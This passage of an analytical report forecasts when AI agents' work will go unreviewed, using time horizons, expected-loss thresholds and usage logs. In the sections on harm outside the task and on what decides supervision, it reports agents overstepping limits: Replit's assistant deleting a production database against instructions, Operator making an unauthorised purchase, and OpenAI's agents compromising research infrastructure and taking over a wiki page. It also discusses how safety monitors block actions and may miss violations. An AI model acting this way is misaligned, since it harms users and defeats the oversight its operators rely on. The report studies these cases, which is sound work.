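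Part of the gap may come from measuring human time differently. METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, this difference could explain up to a factor of ten of the 33, leaving a factor of about three for the real difficulty of the work. The full ratio still applies to forecasts about a week of an experienced employee's time, while the smaller one applies to a week of a newcomer's time.

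### Constant or growing

A constant ratio, even a large one, only delays the date. If the doubling time is four months, a factor of 12 delays it by 14 months, a factor of 33 (five doublings) by 20, and a factor of 41 by 21. Naam accepts this arithmetic and points out that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. The exact ratio therefore matters fairly little, as long as it stays constant.

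A growing ratio is much more damaging. If the horizon on test tasks doubles every D months and the ratio doubles every G months, the horizon on real work doubles every

1 / (1/D − 1/G)

months. With D at four months and G at 12, that is six months. With G at five, it is 20 months. If the ratio grows as fast as the test horizon, agents get no better at real work at all, however steep METR's chart becomes. To go from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week, the real-work horizon has to double 7.2 times. That takes under two and a half years at four months per doubling, but about 12 years at 20.

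Whether the ratio is growing depends on the success rate. The next table uses the October curve and one drawn the same way through OpenAI's March figures. A test horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.4-fold in the seven months from March to October.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 40 min | 3.6-fold |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
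| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

At 35 percent success, the time horizon of agents at OpenAI grew about as fast as the trend on test tasks. At 50 percent it grew slightly more slowly, doubling about every five months. At 80 percent it hardly grew, which agrees with Naam's claim. This is worrying for a forecast about unsupervised work, where the higher success rates matter most.

The bottom row is the least reliable, however. Both curves are based on tasks of two to eight hours, and 16 minutes is far outside that range. OpenAI also rounds its success rates to whole percentages, and because of that rounding alone, the change in the 80 percent horizon could be anything from a fall of a quarter to more than a doubling. Rounding affects the 50 percent horizon much less, with growth between 2.2-fold and 3.3-fold. Naam also had OpenAI's results for shorter tasks, so the evidence for slow growth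 at 80 percent is better than the table alone suggests, but it covers only the four months from June to October.

The same pattern could appear if researchers respond to better agents by giving them vaguer and more demanding requests. Failures on short tasks would then stay common and the 80 percent horizon would not change, even though the agents would do far better on last March's requests. OpenAI could test this by giving its current agents a fixed sample of old tasks.

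Independent evidence gives some reason to expect the ratio to grow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer, and warns that other tasks may not have seen the same speed-up. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, horizons on tests would grow faster than horizons on work that is hard to score. The computer-use agents of 2025 are a counterexample, since they started far behind agents that wrote software but improved at about the same rate.

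For routine technical work at 50 percent success, a constant ratio of 10 to 20 fits OpenAI's figures fairly well. At 80 percent, a forecaster should also calculate the date using a real-work doubling time of six months or more, which moves the forecast for a week-long task from early 2029 to spring 2030 or later.

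## How high success must be before review is dropped

The success rate at which people can sensibly stop reviewing depends on how much harm a failure does, how much effort a check takes and how often the check works. Neither of METR's two success rates, 50 and 80 percent, marks that threshold.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a kind of task with probability p. A failure that goes into use costs L, a review costs c, and the reviewer catches a share d of the failures. The chance that a result is faulty and the reviewer notices is d(1 − p), and each catch avoids a loss of L. Review therefore pays while

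d(1 − p)L > c

and stops paying at a success rate of

p* = 1 − c/(dL)

The table uses a review that costs $50 and catches 80 percent of failures.

| Loss from an uncaught failure | p* | Invented agent's horizon at p* | Successes in a row needed to show that an agent exceeds p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 87.5% | 26 minutes | 23 |
| $5,000 | 98.75% | 2 minutes 17 seconds | 239 |
| $50,000 | 99.875% | 14 seconds | 2,396 |

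If an uncaught failure costs less than $62.50, a $50 review doesn't pay at any success rate.

Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. The last column uses that paper's formula, which assumes 95 percent confidence and independent tasks. Someone has to review all those results to confirm that they are successes. A company that runs 50 tasks a week would need 48 weeks to collect 2,396 successes, and by then it would probably be using a newer model.

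Lonkar's rule uses the error rate that remains after review instead of the share of failures caught. The difference matters when the agent's success rate is near 100 percent, because reviewers sometimes change correct answers. If 1 percent of reviewed results are wrong however good the agent is, review makes the results worse once the agent succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, so it isn't worth doing even if it is free.

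The simple rule also assumes that a caught failure costs nothing to fix. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) subtract the cost of redoing the work and allow for the redo to fail as well. If redoing a task costs $200 and works 90 percent of the time, catching a $500 failure saves $250 on average, and p* falls from 87.5 to 75 percent.

### From a threshold to a task length

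If the loss and the cost of review both grow in proportion to the length of the task, their ratio stays the same and so does p*. The longest task worth leaving unreviewed is then as long as the agent's horizon at p*. The table's third column gives this length for the invented agent, which has a 50 percent horizon of three hours and a slope of 1.

For that agent, the horizon at p* is shorter than the 50 percent horizon by 2.8, 6.3 or 9.6 doublings, depending on the loss. If the horizon doubles every four months, those gaps correspond to delays of 11, 25 and 39 months. Knowing the loss only to within a factor of ten therefore makes the forecast date uncertain by a little over a year, even if everything else is known exactly.

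The loss from a failure can also grow faster than the length of the task. A wrong assumption on the first day of a long project can spoil all the later work that depends on it. Suppose the loss is $500 for a one-hour task and grows with the square of the length, while the $50 cost of review grows in proportion to the length. The invented agent's limit for unreviewed work is then 41 minutes. If its 50 percent horizon quadruples to 12 hours, the limit rises only to 77 minutes. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, so it doubles about every eight months when the horizon doubles every four. A high but fixed p* would delay the forecast date by a constant amount, but here the delay grows as tasks get longer.

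The same arithmetic applies if the loss grows in proportion to length but a review costs $50 however long the task is. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes why a firm might organise work so that the cost of review is roughly fixed. An AI carries out several steps in a row, and a person checks only the final output. If each of six steps has a 95 percent chance of success, all six succeed 74 percent of the time, but the person does one check instead of six. People can therefore stop checking intermediate steps long before it makes sense to stop checking the result.

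Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model the share of an agent's actions that a firm leaves unreviewed. In their model, reviewing only some actions is cheapest when the harm per action is below the cost of a review and errors spread to later work. Otherwise the firm does best to review everything or nothing. They add that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action, or how far errors spread, for agents in use. The dollar figures in examples like these are therefore assumptions, and so is any p* that a forecaster calculates from them.

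### What reviews cost and catch

Making checks cheaper raises p*. If a review costs $5 instead of $50, the threshold for a $500 loss rises from 87.5 to 98.75 percent. Good review tools can therefore delay unsupervised runs while making agents more useful. People seem to respond this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which participants engaged more with checking an AI's output when it took less effort, or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

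Expensive review lowers the success rate at which it can be dropped. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation keeps getting cheaper, while verification gets more expensive where feedback is slow and experts are scarce. It predicts that firms will respond by deploying unverified work. With a $1,000 review and a $5,000 loss, p* is only 75 percent, so review can stop being worth its cost even if the agent doesn't improve.

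Reviewers' time is also limited, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that it does not increase when agents produce more. If a team's reviewers are fully booked, each new review displaces another. If the displaced review would have saved $200 on average, the real cost of the new review is $200, and p* for a $5,000 loss falls from 98.75 to 95 percent.

The share of failures that reviewers catch may be well below 80 percent. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read a log of an agent's steps missed small errors that greatly affected the answer. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

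Huang and colleagues estimate a catch rate from data on a clinician who diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI's help. Checking the AI took about 62 percent as long as diagnosing unaided, yet the clinician caught only 9 percent of its errors. At that catch rate, p* for a $5,000 loss and a $50 review falls from 98.75 to about 89 percent. But the estimate is very weak because it depends on a single case. Of the 38 cases in the data, the clinician with AI got 15 entirely right, compared with 14 for the AI alone.

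A low catch rate lowers p* because review prevents fewer failures for the same cost, but each failure is as expensive as before. At 89 percent success and a loss of $5,000 per failure, unreviewed failures cost an average of about $550 per task. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can deploy agents, finds that attainable reliability depends more on the assumed quality of human review than on the agent's ability. Under the assumption that the human path was right 80 percent of the time, no policy that let an agent handle some cases alone reached a reliability target above 77.5 percent.

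The person who decides whether to check may also bear only part of the loss. An employee who would bear $500 of a $5,000 loss has reason to stop checking at 87.5 percent success, although the company would want checks to continue up to 98.75 percent. In Huang and colleagues' model, a better AI can therefore make work worse by leading people who are bad at checking to stop doing the task themselves and pass on the AI's output unchecked.

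### Retries and automated checks

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 percent of attempts, and an automated test rejects 90 percent of wrong results and accepts every correct one. If attempts are independent and the agent retries until a result passes, 97.6 percent of accepted results are correct. That rate is high enough to drop human review if a failure costs $500, but not if it costs $5,000.

A human reviewer may also miss the wrong results that pass the test. If a reviewer catches only 40 percent of them, p* for a $5,000 loss falls to 97.5 percent, just below the agent's 97.6 percent. Human review then costs more than it saves, even though the remaining failures still cost an average of $122 per task.

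Retrying can even make accepted results less reliable if the agent always fails at the same fifth of the tasks. Each attempt at one of those tasks has a one-in-ten chance of producing a wrong result that passes the test. With one attempt per task, 2.4 percent of accepted results are wrong. With up to ten, a wrong result passes on 65 percent of the tasks the agent cannot do, and 14 percent of accepted results are wrong. A team that relies on tests should therefore limit the number of attempts and send tasks that keep failing to a person.

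### When a person could do the task instead

The rule compares a reviewed agent with an unreviewed one, but a third option is for a person to do the task. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses a similar three-way choice, in which an agent can act on a stored memory, verify it first or not act. In that analysis, an imperfect check is worthwhile only when the stakes are in a middle range.

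For example, suppose an agent's result is wrong 10 percent of the time, a check gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time, and rejecting the result costs $200 because a person then has to do the work. If using a wrong result costs less than $650, using the result is cheaper even after a bad verdict. If using a wrong result costs more than $7,400, rejecting the result is cheaper even after a good verdict. In both cases the check is worth nothing because it cannot change the decision.

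This helps explain why METR sets the threshold at 98 percent or more for some critical tasks whose results are hard to verify. When verification is poor, review cannot make up for an unreliable agent, so the agent has to compete with a person on its own. The simple rule would instead lower the threshold for these tasks, because a check that catches almost nothing is hardly worth doing.

Suppose a person charges $200 for a task and gets it right 99 percent of the time, and a failure costs $20,000. The expected cost of having the person do it is then $400. If running an agent costs next to nothing, the agent is cheaper than the person only if it succeeds more than 98 percent of the time. A $50 review that catches one failure in ten saves money only when the agent succeeds less than 97.5 percent of the time, and at those rates the reviewed agent costs at least $500 per task, more than the person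 does. Such work would go from people to unsupervised agents without a period of human review in between. Huang and colleagues' model also contains abrupt switches from manual work to unchecked delegation.

### Is 80 percent a natural level?

METR's 80 percent horizon gives the length of task that agents are ready to do alone only for work where p* is about 80 percent. If reviewers catch 80 percent of failures, p* is 80 percent when a failure costs 6.25 times as much as a review. Some work, such as a first draft or an exploratory analysis, might fit this. For example, if checking an hour's work takes ten minutes, and a failure only means spending an hour redoing it, p* is 79 percent. At the same catch rate, p* is 50 percent when a failure costs only 2.5 times as much as a review.

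Outside such cases, 80 percent has no special status. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) calculates the uncertainty cut-off below which a robot should act on its own prediction instead of deferring. When errors are penalized lightly compared with deferring, the best cut-off is 1.0, which means the robot acts on every prediction. The best cut-off falls to 0.236 when an error is penalized 20 times as heavily as deferring, and the robot then defers often.

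In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to drawing any conclusions about reliability from a 50 percent horizon. When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, some commentators said that the model had gone beyond what the chart could measure. Marcus replied that there was still plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80 percent success and more at 95 percent, and that nobody had data at 95 or 99 percent.

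Marcus is right that a 50 percent horizon doesn't measure dependable work. An agent that fails half the time needs a reviewer when failure would cause losses like most of those in the examples above. But the 50 percent trend helps forecast when horizons at higher success rates will reach a given length, even if the delay at 95 or 99 percent is uncertain.

How predictable the failures are also matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. By the expected-loss rule, a 90 percent success rate is enough to drop review when a failure costs $500, whether or not the failures are predictable. When a failure costs $5,000, 90 percent is too low to drop review for all tasks, and some can go unreviewed only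 if it is known which ones the agent does reliably.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service, running each task five times. Their overall reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rephrased instructions, and how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. The score improved only a little over the period, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in general assistance. It excludes raw accuracy by design, so the success rate p could still have risen quickly. The small improvement suggests that identifying which tasks are safe to leave unreviewed has not become much easier.

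Sorting cases also creates work for people. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) simulated an agent on records of a real business process and sent uncertain decisions to a person. Stricter escalation rules raised the share of cases the agent completed safely, but also the number of human interventions per case.

### Harm outside the task

A success rate measures how often an agent completes its task and leaves out any damage it causes along the way. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase the user had not authorised. A program that scores only the finished work can count such runs as successes.

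The rule therefore needs another term. Let v be the chance that a run causes harm outside the task, H the cost of that harm, and e the share of it that review prevents. Review pays while

d(1 − p)L + evH > c

If evH is greater than c, review is worth its cost even when p is 100 percent. For example, if the harm costs $1 million and review prevents half of it, a $50 review is worthwhile when more than one run in 10,000 causes such harm. Showing that the true rate is lower would take about 30,000 harmless runs in a row.

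Anyone who has seen only ordinary failures can also underestimate L, the average loss from a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, and recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task instead of only the final result. If people can undo every failure for $100 and a review costs $50, p* is 37.5 percent. If one failure in 100 is instead irreversible and costs $100,000, the average loss is $1,099 and p* is 94 percent. A sample of 20 failures would have an 82 percent chance of including none of the irreversible ones.

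Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. On the customer-service benchmark, they found that recent frontier models broke rules much less often than older ones, and that serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. These results are some evidence that v is falling, but an AI model judged the violations. The severity scale also runs only from 0.25 to 1, so the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest, while real losses can differ by a factor of thousands.

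The extra term also affects which kind of review is worthwhile. Inspecting the finished result comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, so e is close to zero for that kind of harm unless someone can restore the data. Requiring approval for risky actions or limiting what the agent can access can prevent the deletion. If access limits cap the damage at $10,000 instead of $1 million, then at one harmful run in 10,000 the benefit of review from this term drops from $50 to 50 cents per run, and whether human review is worthwhile again depends almost entirely on p.

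## How long agents are left alone in practice

The forecasting argument also assumes that people stop reviewing an agent's work once it is reliable enough. Companies that sell agents can partly check this from their logs, which record how long an agent works between human messages, who approves its actions and how often someone stops it.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from its public API, which customers use to build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The API covers more kinds of work, but Anthropic could only examine individual tool calls there, such as one command or one message. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records and nobody read them.

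The study mainly measures how long a turn lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell, and Anthropic put it at about 42 minutes in February.

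Anthropic suspects that the decline came from new users and from people returning to more tightly defined work after the holidays. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which can lower the 99.9th percentile even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose 2 in 1,000 of experienced users' turns last more than 45 minutes, and none of the newcomers' do. If each group accounts for half of all turns, 1 in 1,000 turns is that long, which puts the 99.9th percentile at 45 minutes. If the newcomers' share rises to three quarters, only 1 in 2,000 turns is that long, and the 99.9th percentile drops below 45 minutes.

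Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Why turn length and time horizon are not comparable

Time horizons can't be compared directly with turn lengths, because a horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, while a turn is timed by how long the agent runs. When the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes, METR's 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, but this doesn't mean people were using only a seventh of the autonomy available. An agent that works eight times as fast as a person finishes a four-hour task in half an hour. A model twice as fast as that would finish it in 15 minutes, so turns can get shorter as agents improve.

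The tasks also differ. METR chooses tasks that show where agents begin to fail, whereas turn lengths depend on what people ask for, which is mostly small jobs. In METR's tests the agent has no human to consult, but a Claude Code turn ends as soon as Claude asks a question. A turn's full length counts even if the work is useless.

Long turns can also be mostly idle. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyses records of Claude Code use at other companies, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software checks. Another ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output. Jellyfish confuses run time with time horizon when it infers from METR's trend that agents will be able to run for up to four hours by the end of 2026.

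Nor does the length of a turn show whether anyone reviewed the result afterwards.

### Less approval but more interruption

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

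Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something goes wrong, which takes far less attention. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four turns with around ten actions each. Approving every action would take about 40 decisions per session, while interrupting 9 percent of turns would take roughly one interruption every three sessions.

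Some users were watching, because they interrupted the agent, but nobody knows how many were watching during the 91 percent of turns without an interruption. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, in which case experience changes behaviour less than it appears to.

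Claude also shortens its own turns by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of its stops), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). An agent that asked fewer questions would have longer turns, but it might only be guessing more often.

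### Unused autonomy or justified caution

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly across several model releases. If ability were the only limit, turn length should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic's employees also intervened less and the agent succeeded more, which supports the same conclusion. If the overhang is real, long unsupervised runs could become common without further improvement in the models.

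But users may hold back because failures can be damaging. Opus 4.5 reached 80 percent success only on tasks of under half an hour, and under the expected-loss rule even 80 percent is too low to drop review for most work where failures are damaging. Some OpenAI researchers give a similar reason for checking closely, complaining in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) of "AI slop" that people have to review before using it at larger scale. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* likewise argues that METR's record result for Claude Mythos Preview won't by itself persuade American companies to give up control.

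Anthropic's API data give some support to this reading. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine system checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. We would expect this pattern if people supervised more closely where mistakes would do more harm. However, these examples come from the extremes of the data, and automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy.

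Other API figures fit the cost explanation less well. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, where an agent has more opportunities to fail. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may account for more of the complex tasks. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

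Only 0.8 percent of API actions appeared to be irreversible, but longer sessions are more likely to include one. If the same rate applied independently to each of 40 actions, about 27 percent of sessions would contain at least one irreversible action.

Usage logs can't settle the disagreement because they don't show what would have happened if people had let agents run longer. A company could find out by letting the agents of some randomly chosen users run longer and comparing their failures with those of other users' agents. Without such a test, the case that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them is reasonable for programming, where people can run the result and undo most mistakes, but much weaker for law, medicine or finance, where, as Anthropic notes, checking the work may take considerable effort.

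### Usage since the study

Anthropic's June study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of planning decisions (what to do) but only 20 percent of execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

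Claude also did more work alone when the person instructing it had more expertise in the task. A prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Part of that gap exists because experts do different work. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found 9 percent more actions for each step up a five-point scale of expertise, or about 41 percent more from novice to expert.

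The June study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Non-interactive use includes agents that run on a schedule or inside another program, so the study probably misses many of the longest unattended runs.

Jellyfish Research found a 99.9th percentile turn length of 94 minutes in the spring of 2026, about twice Anthropic's figure. This can't be treated as a later point in Anthropic's series, because the users differ and Jellyfish counts idle time within a turn. Its median turn was one minute, the shortest length its method can record. In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.6 stayed around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7 they briefly exceeded 150 minutes, then settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish thinks users test what a new model can do before their use stabilises.

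At OpenAI, the big change has been in the total time agents run. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Infobae specifies that these are calendar days and that the figure is 11 times the level in May. With a five-day week, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per working day, so the increase since August was larger than the rise from 3.1 to 5.7.

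Much of this time comes from agents running in parallel. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that over 10 percent ran at least 16. Sixteen agents that each run for half an hour add up to one eight-hour agent-workday, although none is left alone for more than half an hour.

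Still, the total limits how closely anyone can supervise. At 5.7 agent-workdays, a researcher's agents run for a combined 46 hours or so a day. A researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours a day, weekends included, could give each hour of agent work only about ten minutes of attention. In May, when agents ran for about four hours a day, the same researcher could have given each hour of agent work two hours. Supervision per hour of agent work fell at OpenAI even though agents still could not complete most of the longer tasks without help.

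### Whether horizon growth would have predicted these figures

The next table compares changes in agent use with the growth of a time horizon that doubles every four months. It also includes the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents, which rose from $14 a day in late March to more than $600 in mid-August, according to Tunguz, an investor.

| Measure | Period | Change in use | Growth of the horizon |
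|---|---|---|---|
| Median Claude Code turn | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Almost none | About 2-fold |
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Late September to early January | About 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Running time per OpenAI researcher | May to October 2026 | 11-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Median spending at OpenAI | Late March to mid-August 2026 | Over 40-fold | 2.2-fold |

The horizon trend would have predicted far too much growth for the median turn and far too little for OpenAI. It matched the longest turns until January, then overestimated them. Starting from 25 minutes in late September, it gives about 56 minutes in mid-February, when Anthropic's figure was 42 minutes.

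Interventions track the time horizon more closely. Between August and December, average interventions per session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They would have fallen to 2.7 if tasks had stayed the same and agents had needed help half as often each time the horizon doubled. But employees may have moved to harder tasks as the agent improved, and two averages from one company are not enough to establish a relationship.

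OpenAI's growth started very low because most of its researchers hardly used agents at the start of the year. Once everyone uses them, further growth has to come from running more agents per person or giving them longer tasks, and past growth in spending is a poor predictor of either.

### What else decides how much people supervise

Product defaults affect how much people supervise agents. Claude Code requires manual approval unless the user changes the setting, so part of the difference between new and experienced users may reflect who has changed it. If Anthropic made automatic approval the default, far more sessions would run without manual approval the next day, with the same model. Newer features also make it easier to leave agents alone. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists functions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that run agents in the background or on a schedule. The most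 automated setups work through a queue of tasks and need a person only when something fails, which Osmani calls "management by exception".

Automated approval lets companies run more agents than people could watch. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checked every action before it happened. In more than one billion decisions that month, it blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

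These monitors check for dangerous behaviour, so they can replace a person who approves actions but not one who checks whether the work is correct. The blocking rate may be low because agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, or because the monitor misses it when they do. Anthropic would need to test the monitor on known violations to find out which.

When agents produce more than people can read, reviewers may let more work through, or a company may slow the agents down until people catch up. Much of the checking can remain to be done after publication. OpenAI released AI-generated mathematics in October, and The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Readers could find the errors before much depended on the proofs, which isn't true of a faulty payment or a wrong prescription.

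Liability affects how much of the loss from an agent's mistakes falls on whoever decides whether to review its work. A hospital that has to pay for those mistakes has more reason to keep a doctor in charge than one whose supplier pays. If the supplier pays, it would have more reason to require a human check. None of the usage data record who would pay for a failure, so they can't show how strong this effect is.

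Competition encourages companies to supervise agents less when slower companies lose customers or fall behind in research. In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that a laboratory would be at a serious disadvantage if it restricted agents while others kept using them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that its figures for automation, oversight and computing power would probably change if companies coordinated on the pace of development.

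Companies can also withdraw autonomy they have granted. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used to train models, restored it with tighter restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it added further restrictions on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

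In the week after those August restrictions, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so total computing power across those workloads fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers' use of coding agents kept growing, with median daily spending rising from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The restrictions therefore temporarily held back particular models and kinds of training but did not reduce OpenAI's overall reliance on agents.

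OpenAI reported in November that documented human work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, growing faster after the July incident. Outsiders may not hear about every such incident. In September, Fortune (2026) described evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

OpenAI imposed the August restrictions on a model that might be too capable. Greater ability can therefore lead a company to allow an agent less autonomy, at least until its safeguards improve, but anyone who forecasts from time horizons alone assumes that greater ability always brings unsupervised work closer.

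## A worked forecast and its range

A forecast about unsupervised work needs an event that an outsider could verify. For example, a forecaster could name a firm in advance and track the software tasks given to its agents that would take a person about eight hours. The event would occur in the first quarter in which agents complete most of those tasks and the firm uses the results without human review. The dates calculated for this event illustrate how the assumptions combine and are not predictions.

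Before the agent starts, someone should estimate how long the task would take a skilled person new to the project, as in METR's tests. The estimate should come first because a quick success can make a task look smaller than it was. The firm should also report what share of its eight-hour tasks it gives to agents, since it could otherwise make the forecasted event happen by giving them only the few easiest tasks.

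Using a result does not prove that the agent completed the task. Malo and colleagues point out that merging an agent's change does not show that the whole product is reliable. They also describe a physicist who found an invalid calculation in an agent's code even though the code had passed its numerical tests. A task should therefore count as completed only if nobody has to withdraw or repair the result within, say, three months.

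### From a 16-hour horizon to a date

The calculation starts on 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It uses a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which give a slope β of 0.84.

Suppose the firm stops reviewing at 95 percent success. Under the expected-loss rule, this is the right threshold if a review costs $50 and catches 80 percent of failures, and an uncaught failure costs $1,250. At 95 percent success, the log-logistic curve gives a horizon of 29 minutes. Eight hours is about 16 times as long, or four doublings away. A real-work ratio of 10 adds 3.3 doublings, and a ratio of 33 adds five. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow much as the 50 and 80 percent horizons have, so this forecast uses the same doubling time.

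| Real-work ratio | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| 10 | 7.4 | October 2028 | August 2030 |
| 33 | 9.1 | May 2029 | August 2031 |

These dates leave out any delay between when agents become reliable enough and when people stop checking their work. A ratio of 1 means the firm's work is as tidy as METR's tasks. A ratio of 10 is at the low end of what OpenAI's figures suggest for routine technical work at 50 percent success, and Naam calculates a ratio of 33 for OpenAI at 80 percent success.

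Nobody has published a ratio at 95 percent success, and it could be larger at that level. If more than one request in 20 is too ambiguous for any agent to get right, success can't reach 95 percent at any task length, and the event never happens under this rule. The ratio may also differ greatly at other firms, since METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

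Starting from a newer model changes the forecast little. If GPT-6 Astra had a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and the same slope, every date in the four-month column would be one to two months earlier.

### Which inputs move the date most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values: a required success rate of 95 percent, a slope of 0.84, a doubling time of four months, a real-work ratio of 10 and no adoption delay. With all inputs at these values, the forecast is October 2028.

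| Input | Range | Date of the event | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4 to 7 months | October 2028 to August 2030 | 22 months |
| Required success rate | 80 to 99 percent | November 2027 to September 2029 | 22 months |
| Real-work ratio | 1 to 33 | September 2027 to May 2029 | 20 months |
| Adoption delay | 0 to 12 months | October 2028 to October 2029 | 12 months |
| Slope | 1.02 to 0.60 | July 2028 to June 2029 | 12 months |

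The top three inputs are practically tied, and slightly different ranges would change their order. The doubling time also affects how much the others matter, because it determines how long each doubling they add takes. Lengthening it from four to seven months delays the event by 12 months if the real-work ratio is 1, but by 27 months if the ratio is 33.

A slowdown partway through delays the event less than a slower pace from the start. If growth slows as *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts, and the doubling time rises from four to seven months at the start of 2027, the middle case moves to February 2030. If the doubling time rises a year later, the middle case is May 2029, only seven months later than with no slowdown.

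Growth could also speed up. If the twofold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic applied across the industry from October 2026, the event would come in October 2027. METR's range runs from 1.3 times, which would put the event in about May 2028, to 3 times, which would put it in June 2027.

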